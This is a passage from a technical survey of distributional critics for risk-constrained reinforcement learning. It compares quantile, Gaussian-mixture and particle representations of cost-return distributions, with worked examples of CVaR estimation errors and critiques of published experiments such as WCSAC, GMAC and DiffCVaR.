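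In a Bellman update, the critic compares each of its N values with all N targets c + γθ_j from the next state. The sample gradients are unbiased, whereas minimizing a Wasserstein distance between samples and predictions generally gives the wrong answer. Dabney and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the Bellman update followed by the quantile projection is a γ-contraction in the largest gap between matching quantiles. Repeated exact updates therefore converge to a single set of values, although these need not be the true quantiles.

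The method was tested in a grid world where random moves, wind and a doorway gave the returns several peaks. With 32 quantiles, the predicted distribution approached the one measured in 1,000 simulated runs. This is good evidence that quantiles can capture several peaks, but weaker evidence about rare, large costs, because the returns were between 0 and 1 and the test averaged the error over all quantiles.

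The pinball gradient depends only on whether a target is above or below the prediction. If the prediction is 100, targets of 101 and 10,000 raise it by the same amount. This keeps training stable when a few costs are enormous. It also means the highest quantile reflects how often costs exceed it, but not by how much.

### The Huber variant and its bias

The pinball loss has a sharp corner at zero error. Dabney and colleagues suspected this could hurt neural network training, so they also tried a version that is quadratic for errors up to a threshold κ and linear beyond it. With κ = 1, this quantile Huber loss raised the median score on 57 Atari games from 199% to 211% of a human baseline.

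Its minimizer is no longer exactly a quantile, because within the quadratic region the size of an error matters as well as its sign. In the running example, the 0.95-quantile is 100 and the minimizer with κ = 1 is 99.5, which is close enough. If a programmer rescales the costs so that 100 becomes 1, but κ stays at 1, all errors fall inside the quadratic region and the minimizer is 0.68, or 68 on the original scale. The bias can be as large as κ, so κ should be small compared with the costs that matter.

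Replacing the pinball loss with the Huber loss could affect safety experiments. In the quantile version of WCSAC, Yang and colleagues used the Huber loss with κ = 1 and converted the episode budget into a limit on discounted cost. For a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, that limit is only 2.5. They warned that the Huber loss may bias the predicted cost distribution, and left the size of the bias to future research.

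### Reading CVaR from the quantiles

The CVaR estimate is the average of the highest αN of the critic's N quantiles. If αN is not a whole number, the lowest quantile included gets a partial weight. With 32 quantiles and α = 0.1, for example, the estimate is the sum of the top three quantiles and a fifth of the fourth, divided by 3.2.

A critic with 16 quantiles has midpoint levels from about 0.031 to 0.969. In the running example, the true quantile is 0 up to level 0.9 and 100 above it. Only the two highest levels, 0.906 and 0.969, are above 0.9, so a perfectly trained critic outputs fourteen zeros and two values of 100. Its mean is 200/16 = 12.5, while the true mean is 10. At α = 0.25, the CVaR estimate is the average of the top four values, 100, 100, 0 and 0, which is 50 instead of the correct 40. At α = 0.1, the estimate is 100, which is correct.

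The overestimate occurs because two quantiles represent 12.5% of episodes, but only 10% are costly. A small change in the policy can reverse the error. If 9% of episodes are costly, level 0.906 falls among the zeros and only one quantile is 100, so the estimated mean drops to 6.25, below the true mean of 9.

Now suppose that only 2% of episodes cost 100. All 16 levels are below 0.98, so every quantile is 0 and the critic estimates CVaR at α = 0.1 as 0, when the true value is 20. In general, N midpoint quantiles miss any event at the top of the distribution whose probability is below 1/(2N). This threshold is 3.1% for 16 quantiles and 0.25% for the 200 that Dabney and colleagues used.

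Bootstrapping can make the omission much worse. Suppose a robot has a 2% chance of crashing at each of 50 steps, and a crash costs 100 and ends the episode. The probability of a crash during the episode is 64%. At the last step, a perfectly trained critic with 16 quantiles predicts only zeros. One step earlier, its target is 100 with probability 0.02 and otherwise comes from the next step's quantiles, which are all 0. It predicts only zeros again, and the same happens at every step back to the start. With 200 quantiles, the critic would miss a 0.2% risk at each of 1,000 steps, which amounts to an 86% chance of a crash.

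These results assume the pinball loss and exact updates. Under the same assumptions, a categorical critic with atoms at 0 and 100 would add the small probabilities correctly and predict a 64% chance of a crash in the first case. It can represent a probability of 0.02 directly, as long as its grid reaches the cost of the event. A critic with fixed quantiles can represent an event of any cost, but only if the event is probable enough.

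### Sampling the levels

The implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the level τ as an input, so a single network can output any quantile. Dabney and colleagues (2018) turn τ into a vector of features using 64 cosine waves, multiply it element by element with the features of the state, and pass the result through further layers. Each update draws random levels for the predictions and for the targets, then applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair. Drawing eight levels of each kind gave most of the benefit on six Atari games.

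Sampling makes CVaR easy to estimate. For costs, a program averages the network's outputs at levels drawn between 1 − α and 1. Sampling also removes the fixed cutoff at 1/(2N), because any level can occur in training. In the running example at α = 0.25, a perfectly trained network's CVaR estimates would average 40, but with 32 sampled levels per estimate, their standard deviation would be 8.7 because each level gives either 0 or 100.

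Training also rarely samples high quantile levels. If an update draws eight levels for a transition, there is a 43% chance that none exceeds 0.9 and a 92% chance that none exceeds 0.99. The accuracy of the tail estimate then depends on how well the network generalizes from nearby levels. Dabney and colleagues left open whether the convergence proof for fixed quantiles extends to this method.

In tests on 57 games, the median score was 178% of the human baseline for C51, 193% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN. The agents chose actions by the predicted mean, so these scores do not measure how accurately they predicted the tails of the return distribution. In a separate test on six games, choosing actions by the average of the worst tenth of predicted returns raised the average score on two games and lowered it on two others.

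### Crossing quantiles

A quantile function never decreases as the level rises, but a network's quantile estimates can violate this rule. Each level has its own loss, and the basic method does not force the output at 0.95 to be at least as high as the output at 0.90. Chang and colleagues list this problem, known as quantile crossing, as a weakness of quantile critics because the outputs may not form a valid distribution.

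When quantile estimates cross, a critic can understate risk. Suppose its predicted costs at the four highest levels, from lowest to highest, are 60, 95, 90 and 80. Averaging the predictions at the top two levels gives 85, but the two largest predictions average 92.5. The simplest remedy is to sort the predictions before averaging the tail. Sorting leaves the overall mean unchanged and cannot increase the average distance from the true quantiles, because it matches low estimates with low quantiles and high estimates with high ones.

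Another remedy prevents crossing by having the network output the lowest quantile and a series of non-negative gaps. Each higher quantile is the lowest quantile plus the gaps up to it, so an error in one gap shifts all the quantiles above it. For an IQN, sorting outputs sampled only from the worst α fraction does not change their average. To correct for crossing, a program would have to sample from the whole distribution and select the highest outputs, or use a network whose output cannot decrease as τ rises.

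### Why extreme quantiles are noisy

High quantiles are hard to learn even when the critic has enough levels. With n independent observed costs, the variance of an estimated τ-quantile q is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (n f(q)²),

where f(q) is the probability density at q. The fraction of observations below q has variance τ(1 − τ)/n. Dividing by the squared density converts this error in probability into an error in cost. Where the density is low, a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in cost. Towards the top of the distribution τ(1 − τ) shrinks, but for most distributions with a long upper tail f(q)² shrinks faster, so the variance grows.

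For example, if costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, the standard error of a quantile estimated from 100 observations is 1.0 at the median, 5.6 at level 0.969 and 9.9 at level 0.99. If the tail is heavier, with a probability of (10/x)² of exceeding a cost x above 10, the 0.99-quantile is 100 and its standard error is about 50. Extreme-value methods try to reduce such errors by extrapolating from less extreme costs.

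The formula does not apply to the running example, which has no density between its two peaks, so the estimate jumps from one peak to the other. With 100 observed episodes, the estimated quantile at level 0.906 is 100 if at least ten episodes are costly, which has a probability of 55%, and 0 otherwise. A critic's errors can also be larger than the formula gives, because its targets include its own predictions and are not independent.

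Disagreement among several critics can show where the estimates are unstable. Tetteh and Fleming measure it in the CVaR estimates, whereas *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures it separately for each quantile. Both subtract a multiple of the disagreement to encourage exploration, while a cautious constraint would add it.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* bounds the resulting error in CVaR. If δ is the root mean squared error over all quantiles, the CVaR estimate is wrong by at most δ/√α, which is 3.2δ at α = 0.1. With δ = 2 and a predicted CVaR of 25, the true CVaR is at most 31.3. If only the predicted mean is known, and it is 25, the limit is 270. But δ is unknown. When 16 quantiles miss a 2% chance of a cost of 100, δ is 14.1, but the training loss does not reflect this error because none of the trained levels lies in the top 2%.

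### Gaussian and quantile versions of WCSAC

Yang and colleagues, who developed WCSAC, made the first direct comparison of Gaussian and quantile cost critics by replacing their Gaussian critic with an IQN. Their journal paper appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2023. *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) is a short workshop summary of this work.

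Yang and colleagues began with a toy problem in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. Greater risk brings more reward but more cost. In one version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is approximately Gaussian. In the other, a spy whose average reward is too low after five missions has to retire, which gives the cost distribution two peaks. They ran each trained policy for 10,000 episodes.

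Both critics met the CVaR limit of 25 in the first version. In the second, where the limit was 15, the quantile critic met it at every risk level tested. The Gaussian critic met it only for α between 0.7 and 1, and its violations grew as α fell.

Yang and colleagues explain the violations by saying that a Gaussian can underestimate CVaR when the distribution has two peaks. The published reward ranges make this explanation doubtful. Even a spy who takes no risk has only a 22.5% chance of early retirement, so the low-cost peak is the smaller one. If a fifth of episodes have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 15, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives a CVaR of 22 at α = 0.1, well above the true value of 15. The learned variance may have been too low, as can happen when the critic trains on single transitions, but the experiment does not test this.

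They then used three navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with ten seeds per method and 1,000 test episodes in total. StaticEnv has one fixed hazard. In PointGoal, the robot must reach a goal among several hazards, and in CarButton, a car must press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving objects. Each cell below gives the average return, the average cost and CVaR at α = 0.5, which is the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

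| Task | Gaussian, trained at α = 1 | Quantile, trained at α = 1 | Gaussian, trained at α = 0.5 | Quantile, trained at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv (budget 8) | 0.75 / 8.04 / 13.42 | 0.46 / 7.83 / 9.61 | 0.66 / 6.16 / 7.30 | 0.40 / 5.10 / 7.18 |
| PointGoal (budget 25) | 23.08 / 40.39 / 61.19 | 15.46 / 23.41 / 28.74 | 19.50 / 37.23 / 38.29 | 9.23 / 20.80 / 22.60 |
| CarButton (budget 25) | 11.45 / 65.03 / 80.86 | 1.40 / 24.02 / 32.34 | 7.06 / 58.51 / 62.97 | 0.64 / 15.95 / 20.13 |

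In all three tasks, the quantile critic met the constraint it trained on. The Gaussian critic met its constraint only in StaticEnv at α = 0.5, where it also earned a higher return than the quantile critic. In the two harder tasks, the quantile critic was safer but earned much lower returns. At α = 0.5, its return was less than half the Gaussian critic's in PointGoal and less than a tenth in CarButton.

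The Gaussian shape assumption cannot explain most of the difference in safety. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, so the Gaussian formula has no effect, yet the average cost in PointGoal was 40.4 with the Gaussian critic and 23.4 with the quantile critic. At α = 0.5, the Gaussian version's costs in PointGoal varied little, and their average alone was far above the budget. Yang and colleagues found that its Lagrange multiplier soon settled at a low value, apparently because the critic wrongly estimated that the policy was safe. They suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and reduces overfitting, but they did not test this separately.

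PPO-Lagrangian, which constrains only the mean cost, controlled the average without modelling a distribution. In PointGoal, its average cost was 24.5 and its return was 17.8, higher than the quantile critic's 15.5 at α = 1. However, its CVaR at 0.5 was 30.1, which was over budget. Of the methods compared, only the quantile critic trained at α = 0.5 kept the average cost over the worst half of episodes within budget on all three tasks. The worst half is still a broad tail. In PointGoal, an average cost of 22.6 over that half would allow the worst tenth of episodes to average as much as 113.

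## Mixture critics

A mixture critic models the distribution of the cost return as a weighted sum of Gaussians, called components, each with its own mean and width. Unlike a histogram or a list of quantiles, it learns both the costs and their probabilities. The running example needs only two narrow components, one at 0 with weight 0.9 and one at 100 with weight 0.1.

### From network outputs to a distribution

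With K components, the predicted density of the cost return is

p(z | s, a) = Σ_k w_k N(z; μ_k, σ_k²),

so the network has to output K weights, K means and K widths. Nam, Kim and Park (2021), in *GMAC*, describe the usual way to do this. The means can take any value, so the network outputs them directly. The variances must be positive, so each passes through the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ). The weights must be positive and sum to 1, so they pass through a softmax. Scores of 0 and −2.2, for example, give weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A critic with five components needs 15 numbers per prediction.

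Because K is fixed, such a critic is nonparametric only in the loose sense.

### Why the components multiply

The Bellman update suits Gaussians because shifting or scaling a Gaussian gives another Gaussian. If the cost of the present step is a fixed number c, a component N(μ, σ²) at the next state becomes

N(c + γμ, γ²σ²)

with the same weight. Suppose the prediction at the next state is 0.9 N(5, 2²) + 0.1 N(100, 10²), the present cost is 5 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 0.9 N(9.5, 1.8²) + 0.1 N(95, 9²), with no approximation.

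When the next state is random, the correct distribution can have more components than the K that the network outputs. If two next states are possible and each has its own K components, the correct distribution at the present state contains all 2K of them, each with its old weight multiplied by the probability of its state. With five components and two possible next states at every step, ten updates would produce 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 components. A continuous state space would produce infinitely many. Training must therefore fit a K-component mixture to the larger one.

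The corridor example shows how a mixture fit can misestimate CVaR. The cost return is 5, 50 or 95 with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The best two-component fit by likelihood puts a narrow component at 5 and covers both higher costs with one wide component, N(72.5, 22.5²), of weight 0.2. At α = 0.1 this fit gives a CVaR of 90.5, while the true value is 95 and a single Gaussian gives 69. At α = 0.05 the two-component fit gives 101, above the true value of 95, because the wide component extends past the highest possible cost.

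### The sampled cross-entropy loss

Shahriari, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Gaussian mixture critics in off-policy reinforcement learning*, never build the larger mixture. Their method draws samples from it and raises the predicted density at those samples. For each stored transition, a program takes four steps:

1. Draw M actions from the policy at the next state.
2. For each action, draw N returns z′ from a target network, a copy of the critic that changes only periodically and so keeps the targets stable.
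3. Move each sample to r + γz′, where r is the observed reward, or the observed cost in a cost critic.
4. Average −log p(r + γz′ | s, a) over all the samples.

The result estimates the cross-entropy between target and prediction without a grid or projection formula. *Distributional Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Mixture of Gaussians* (Choi, Lee and Oh, 2019) presents an earlier mixture critic with the same motivation.

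As with C51, the cross-entropy loss allows training on one next state at a time. In the corridor example, even a single Gaussian trained this way would learn the correct standard deviation, 28.8, instead of the 14.7 that WCSAC's loss can produce.

Shahriari and colleagues often simplify the first step by using only the policy's most probable action. This shortcut is reasonable for a reward critic but would be risky for a cost critic. If one in fifty of the policy's randomly sampled actions steers into a hazard, the targets would never include those actions, and the critic would underestimate the tail of the policy's cost distribution.

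### Results against C51

The main experiment compared a five-component mixture critic, C51 and an ordinary critic that predicts only the mean on 25 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds. All three trained the actor with the MPO algorithm and shared the same network design, except that the ordinary critic had an extra layer of 51 units to keep the comparison fair. The mixture matched C51 on easier tasks and did clearly better on the hardest humanoid and manipulation tasks. Shahriari and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced MPO with another actor-critic algorithm, DDPG. Because the tasks have standardized rewards, one range of return values works for all of them, so the comparison did not test C51's main weakness, its need for a range set in advance.

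This reversed a 2018 finding by Barth-Maron and colleagues that a mixture critic performed worse than the categorical one. The number of components does not seem to explain the change, since performance varied little with it, although the humanoid tasks seemed to need more than one. The initial width mattered more, and very small values worked better on the manipulation tasks.

To find out why the distributional loss helps, Shahriari and colleagues examined a critic with a single Gaussian. Up to constants, its loss is

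(μ − μ̄)²/σ² + σ̄²/σ² + ln σ²,

where μ̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the target. This differs from ordinary squared error in two ways: the division by σ² gives uncertain transitions less weight, and learning σ gives the shared layers of the network an additional task. They tested each effect separately on four hard tasks. The additional task helped on three of them. The reweighting alone was sometimes catastrophic, but the two together recovered the full benefit.

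So the gain came from better training of the mean, which is all the actor used. Nobody measured whether the predicted tails were right. In a cost critic, the reweighting could slow the correction of the mean where the risk is greatest, because a state with a predicted standard deviation of 30 gets a hundredth of the weight of a state with a standard deviation of 3.

### The Cramér distance and GMAC

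Cross-entropy has a theoretical weakness, which Shahriari and colleagues acknowledge: the Bellman update is not a contraction in it, so the fixed-point argument does not apply. Nam and colleagues minimize the Cramér distance instead, which compares cumulative probabilities:

ℓ₂(F, G) = ( ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz )^(1/2).

Discounting multiplies by γ the width of the region where F and G differ but does not change the size of the difference, so the integral shrinks by a factor of γ and the distance by √γ. At γ = 0.99, the error bound takes 138 updates to halve, twice as many as in the Wasserstein distance. The proof covers exact updates but not the step that fits the result back to K components.

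The squared distance also equals an expression in average gaps between random draws:

ℓ₂² = E|U − V| − ½ E|U − U′| − ½ E|V − V′|,

where U and U′ are independent draws from one distribution and V and V′ from the other. Twice this quantity is the energy distance. *Distributional Soft Bellman Operator under the Cramér Geometry* (2026) recommends this form because a program can estimate it from samples without computing the integral. For Gaussian mixtures it does not even need samples. The difference between two components is itself Gaussian, with mean m = μ_i − μ_j and variance s² = σ_i² + σ_j², and the average size of that difference is

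s √(2/π) exp(−m²/2s²) + m (1 − 2Φ(−m/s)).

The loss is a weighted sum of such terms over all pairs of components. In the appendix to GMAC, the last bracket contains Φ(m/√2) but should contain Φ(−m/s). Code that uses the printed version would compute a negative average distance between well-separated components.

GMAC trains on multi-step targets, which further increase the number of components. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before using the critic's prediction, and the full target mixes the distributions for all n, with weights that decline as n grows. Nam and colleagues keep the number of components fixed by random selection. Their algorithm works backwards through a recorded run. At each step, it shifts and scales a set of components, then randomly replaces some with components from the critic's prediction for that step.

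They first tested the loss on a chain of five states where a reward of −1 or 1 gives the return distribution two peaks. With 15 values and the quantile Huber loss, the prediction understated the variance and misplaced the peaks. Five Gaussians, also with 15 parameters, found both peaks when trained on the energy distance. The Huber loss probably caused much of the error, because its minimizers are no longer quantiles when its threshold is as large as the rewards. But 15 separate values trained on the energy distance also found the peaks, so the result is stronger evidence for the energy distance than for the Gaussians.

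In Atari games, the return distribution predicted by GMAC had a peak at 0 when the agent was about to lose a turn, while that of a quantile network with the Huber loss did not. GMAC's mean score over 57 games was higher than those of QR-DQN, IQN and the actor-critic algorithm PPO, on which it builds, but its median was between those of QR-DQN and IQN. Each GMAC update took 5.3 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 5.2 billion for PPO and 13 billion for the quantile version. Nam and colleagues left risk-sensitive policies to future work.

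The Cramér distance gives little weight to rare, high-cost episodes, a drawback for a safety critic that these tests could not reveal. Under the earlier policy, an episode's cost is 7 with probability 0.99 and 308 with probability 0.01. A critic that misses the high-cost episodes and predicts a certain cost of 7 has a cumulative probability that is off by only 0.01 between 7 and 308, so its squared distance is 0.01² × 301 = 0.03. A critic that predicts the rare event correctly but places the common cost at 7.03 has about the same loss. At α = 0.1, however, the critic that misses the rare event estimates CVaR as 7 instead of 37. With unlimited training, the true distribution still minimizes the loss, but a network with limited capacity can reduce the loss only slightly by representing the rare event.

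Cross-entropy, by contrast, heavily penalizes a critic that misses a rare, large cost. If the critic predicts N(7, 1²), a sample at 308 has a negative log density of about 45,000, so even at a frequency of 1% it adds about 450 to the average loss. The drawback is that each such sample causes a very large update.

In *An Analysis of Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Mixtures*, Antonetti, Donancio and Forbes (2026) conclude that the L² norm, which most of the few earlier papers on such critics use, is unsuitable. The L² distance between the densities of two narrow peaks, for instance, is almost the same whether the peaks are 10 or 100 apart. They propose an optimal transport distance for mixtures and prove convergence for a related dynamic programming algorithm. A transport distance measures how much weight must move from one set of components to another, and how far. If it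 grows with the square of the distance moved, missing the 1% event is as bad as misplacing the common cost by 30, a thousand times the equivalent error under the Cramér distance. Antonetti and colleagues report promising results on some Atari games.

### The CVaR of a mixture

A mixture has no closed formula for its VaR, but a program can find it with a simple search. Write q for the VaR. The probability of exceeding q is the weighted sum of each component's probability of exceeding it, so q solves

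Σ_k w_k Φ((μ_k − q)/σ_k) = α.

The left side falls as q rises. The program can therefore start with an interval that contains the answer and repeatedly discard the half that does not. Twenty halvings narrow an interval of 150 cost units to less than 0.001. CVaR is then the sum of the components' contributions to the tail, divided by the tail mass:

CVaR_α = (1/α) Σ_k w_k [ μ_k Φ((μ_k − q)/σ_k) + σ_k φ((μ_k − q)/σ_k) ].

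In the mixture 0.9 N(5, 2²) + 0.1 N(100, 10²), the common component almost never exceeds 15, so at α = 0.05 the whole tail comes from the rare one. The tail probability of 0.05 is half the rare component's weight, so the quantile q is that component's mean, 100. The rare component contributes 0.1 × (100 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.399) = 5.40, and dividing by 0.05 gives a CVaR of 108.

A single Gaussian with the same mean (14.5) and standard deviation (28.7) gives 14.5 + 2.063 × 28.7 = 74, which is about a third too low.

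The contribution formula is sensitive to errors in q. If the search stopped at 99, the formula would give 116. The minimization formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev avoids this problem. For a mixture it reads

q + (1/α) Σ_k w_k [ (μ_k − q) Φ((μ_k − q)/σ_k) + σ_k φ((μ_k − q)/σ_k) ],

and at q = 99 it still gives 108.0, because a small step away from a minimum changes the value very little. For the same reason, a program can hold q fixed when it computes gradients for the actor. The gradient of CVaR with respect to a component's mean is then the share of the tail that comes from that component. Here it is 1 for the rare component and practically 0 for the common one, so the actor receives no credit for making ordinary episodes cheaper.

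A mixture also weakens the computational argument for the Gaussian in *TRC*, because with five components the search takes about a hundred evaluations of Φ per state and action and needs no sampling.

### Limiting each component separately

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by constraining each component separately. Its mixture describes where obstacles may move rather than a critic's predicted return, but a mixture cost critic could use the same shortcut.

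In their task, a robot crosses a crowd of 20 moving obstacles. Each obstacle continues forward with probability 0.6 or swerves left or right with probability 0.2 each, and a Gaussian describes the uncertainty within each case. At every step, a safety layer checks that the actor's proposed control would not shrink the distance to an obstacle too fast for the room that remains. Since the obstacle's motion is uncertain, the margin by which the robot meets this requirement is a mixture of three Gaussians. The CVaR of each Gaussian, taken over its dangerous tail, must stay on the safe side. Each of these constraints is linear in the control, so the layer can quickly find the permitted control closest to the actor's proposal. Searching for the VaR of the whole mixture would lose this linearity. The layer is also differentiable, so the actor can learn through it which risk level and safety distance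 to set for each obstacle.

*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour, 2022) had earlier split the problem by component for self-driving cars. This works for probabilities because if each component violates the requirement with probability at most 5%, so does any mixture of them. A limit on CVaR is stricter still, since a Gaussian whose CVaR at α = 0.05 lies exactly on the limit has only a 2% probability of violation.

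Wang and colleagues also describe the separate limits as sufficient for the CVaR of the full mixture. This is not true in general, because the tail of a mixture can contain different fractions of its components. Suppose a cost is 10 with probability 0.5 and otherwise follows N(0, 4.84²). At α = 0.05 the two components have CVaRs of 10 and 9.98, both within a limit of 10. The mixture's CVaR is 10.3, because its worst 5% contains only the most extreme 2% of the normal component, and costs of exactly 10 make up the rest.

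More often the shortcut is far too strict. In the worked example, the rare component alone has a CVaR of 120.6, against 108 for the mixture. If its weight fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the mixture's CVaR would drop to 11, but the separate limit would still apply to the rare component's CVaR of 120.6, because it ignores the weights. Ren and colleagues allow each component its own share of the risk, as long as the weighted shares add up to the total, so a rare component could have a looser limit. But in their simulations they gave every component the same share, as Wang and colleagues did later.

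Over 500 test episodes, DiffCVaR reached the goal in 97.0% and collided in 2.6%. BarrierNet, a similar safety layer that assumes predictable obstacles, collided in 16.2%. Without any safety layer, Wang and colleagues' own actor collided in 19.6%. These differences are large, but the simulator gave the safety layer the true mixture, which a real robot would have to estimate. The theory also does not guarantee the low collision rate. At the risk level used in the tests, the formal lower bound on the probability of staying safe shrinks by at least 20% at each step. Over a seven-second run of 70 steps, it falls below one in a million.

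### How mixture critics fail

Several components can settle on the same peak, so that a critic with five components behaves like one with only one or two. This does no harm if the true distribution has a single peak. If it has a small second peak, the merged components may stretch to cover both, which brings back the error of the single Gaussian.

Widths can also shrink towards zero. Under cross-entropy, a component centred exactly on a repeated value can raise its density there without limit by narrowing. This is likely with safety costs because many cost returns are exactly 0. If 90% of targets are 0, narrowing a component at 0 from a width of 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the average loss by about 4, and narrowing it further lowers the loss again. The gradient for the mean contains a factor of 1/σ², which is now a million, so a tiny error causes a huge update. The softplus function keeps the variance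 above zero but sets no useful minimum. A programmer can add a minimum width, such as 1 when the budget is 25. In the running example, that would raise CVaR at α = 0.05 only from 100 to 100.8. The Cramér distance avoids this problem because its loss stays finite as the width shrinks.

Other components go unused. Under cross-entropy, a sample's gradient for a component is proportional to the component's responsibility, its share of the predicted density at that sample. Gaussian Mixture Q-Networks (Gautam, Kamanchi and a co-author, 2026) use these responsibilities directly to update the weights. An idle component can still recover if it is wide enough. Suppose one component is N(5, 2²) with weight 0.999 and an idle one is N(20, 10²) with weight 0.001. A cost of 100 is 47.5 standard deviations from the first component and 8 from the idle one, so the idle one has practically all the responsibility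 and moves towards the sample. Under the Cramér distance, the gradient for a component's mean is proportional to its weight, whatever the sample, so the idle component in this example learns about a thousand times more slowly than the other.

However many components a Gaussian mixture has, its tail beyond the highest ones falls off as fast as its widest Gaussian. For example, if costs exceed any level x above 10 with probability (10/x)², a cost above 400 has a probability of 1 in 1,600. If the critic's widest component is N(100, 50²) with weight 0.01, that component gives such a cost a probability of about 1 in 100 billion. More components can move this error to higher costs, but no finite Gaussian mixture can match this distribution's infinite variance. A generalized Pareto tail, from extreme value theory, decays slowly enough to fit it.

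### Letting the data set the number of components

GMAC and the critic of Shahriari and colleagues both fix the number of mixture components at five and predict rewards, not safety costs. A Dirichlet process mixture is nonparametric in the strict sense because it assumes infinitely many components, though any finite dataset uses only a few of them.

One way to define the weights is to break a stick of length 1. The first component receives a random fraction of the stick, the second a random fraction of what remains, and so on without end. The parameter a controls the fractions. With a = 1, each break takes half of the remaining stick on average, so the expected weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... A larger a spreads the weight over more components. Each component's mean and width come from a prior distribution, which describes what values seem plausible before any data arrive.

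The same model can also be described by how it assigns observations to components. After n observations, the next one joins an existing component that holds n_k of them with prior probability n_k/(n + a), or opens a new component with probability a/(n + a). The model then multiplies each probability by how well that component fits the observed value. Suppose a = 1 and one component holds 99 episodes with costs near 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If the next episode has a cost of 8, it almost certainly joins them. If it has a cost of 100, the existing component's density there is practically zero, so the episode opens a new component even though the prior probability of a new component was only 1%. With a = 1, the expected number of components under the prior is about five after 100 observations and about ten after 10,000.

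This is attractive for safety because a single catastrophic episode can have its own component. But the basic model describes one pool of data, while a critic needs a different distribution for every state-action pair, and most pairs appear in the data at most once. The components would have to share information across states, for example through a network that predicts their weights. A common approximation truncates the stick-breaking process after a fixed number of pieces, which makes the model finite.

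Bootstrapping is also a problem because the model treats each value as new evidence, while the critic repeatedly computes its targets from the same stored transitions and its own predictions. If a program replays 100 transitions a hundred times each, the weight reserved for unseen components falls from about 1% to 0.01%, although the robot has experienced nothing new.

Even with independent data, that reserved weight limits how much the model can learn about rare events. After 100 observed episodes with a = 1, about 1% of the predicted probability belongs to components not yet observed, whose costs come entirely from the prior. If the prior allows very high costs, they fill most of the worst 1%, and the CVaR at α = 0.01 largely reflects the designer's assumptions.

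## Critics that represent the distribution by samples

A critic can also describe a cost distribution with a list of possible costs, called particles, that all have the same probability. Ten particles describe the running example exactly, with nine at 0 and one at 100. As with quantiles, CVaR is the average of the highest αK of the K particles. Unlike quantiles, particles have no assigned levels, so they cannot cross. They also extend easily to several quantities at once, such as reward and cost.

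### Replacing particles at random

The nonparametric approach takes its name from Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, the return distribution particle smoother, keeps a table with K particles for each state. They wrote it for rewards, but it works the same way for costs:

1. Take an action in state s and observe the cost c and the next state s′.
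2. Pick a random particle of s and a random particle v′ of s′.
3. Replace the particle of s with c + γv′.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a set fraction of the K particles has been updated.

The method needs no loss function because c + γv′ is a random draw from the Bellman target. In the corridor example, where the current step has a cost of 5, the new particle is 5 if the robot entered the corridor and 50 or 95 if it entered the crowded room.

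If the other states' particles stay fixed, the K particles of s eventually behave like K independent draws from the target. Morimura and colleagues measure the remaining error with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative probabilities. For large K, its average is at most

√(π/2) × ln 2 / √K ≈ 0.87/√K,

which is 0.087 for 100 particles and 0.027 for 1,000. The typical error at any one level is smaller. With 100 particles, the fraction above the true 0.9-quantile has a standard deviation of 0.03, so the worst tenth of outcomes may get anywhere from 7 to 13 particles.

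This limit applies to the gap to the Bellman target, which depends on the next state's imperfect particles. Since the Bellman update is not a contraction in this distance, the limit does not imply that the particles approach the true return distribution. Morimura and colleagues left convergence to future work.

Random replacement has an advantage over fixed quantiles when an event is rare. In the earlier example, where a crash with a cost of 100 has a 2% chance of happening, a critic with 16 quantiles misses the crash, whereas each of 16 particles has a 2% chance of being 100. The particles' CVaR estimate at α = 0.1 averages 18.8, close to the true value of 20. However, the estimate is noisy and is 0 about 72% of the time, so an actor that uses it just before a single 2% risk will usually get no indication of the risk. Bootstrapping preserves the advantage on average. If each of 50 steps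 carries this risk, the fraction of particles at 100 in the first state averages 64%, which is the correct probability of a crash.

A multi-step version passes a fraction λ of the selected particles on to later states, so that they include several observed rewards before a stored particle provides the rest of the return. Morimura and colleagues tested it on a row of 14 states where an agent moved left or right at random. Each move to the right gave a reward of −1, but leaving at the right end gave +30. They used 1,000 particles per state and, over 500 runs, compared the distribution predicted for one state after 500 steps with the true distribution. Values of λ near 0.95 worked well.

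Morimura and colleagues also put CVaR into SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of each action from the action the agent takes next. Their version sought risk because it averaged only the best fraction of predicted returns. The fraction rose from 0 to 1 over 3,000 steps, so the agent started by pursuing the best possible outcome and ended by maximizing the mean. This was meant to help it find the distant reward of 30, but they warned that such an agent could get stuck where rewards are very noisy. They also defined a risk-averse version but did not test it.

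The method's printed CVaR formula includes one particle too many when the tail contains a whole number of particles. For example, with ten particles and a tail of 0.1, it sums the top two and divides by one.

### Matching particles to a target

A table cannot cover continuous states, so deep particle critics use a network that outputs N particles for any state and action. Changing one particle now changes the others, because they share the network's weights, and training needs a loss that compares two whole sets. Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and Venkatesh, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning via Moment Matching*, published in 2021, use the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

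(1/N²) Σ k(z_i, z_j) + (1/N²) Σ k(y_i, y_j) − (2/N²) Σ k(z_i, y_j),

where the z_i are the predicted particles, the y_j = c + γz′_j are the targets, and each sum runs over all pairs. The kernel k measures how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/h), where h sets the width. The first term pushes the predicted particles apart and the last pulls them towards the targets. The middle term does not depend on the prediction.

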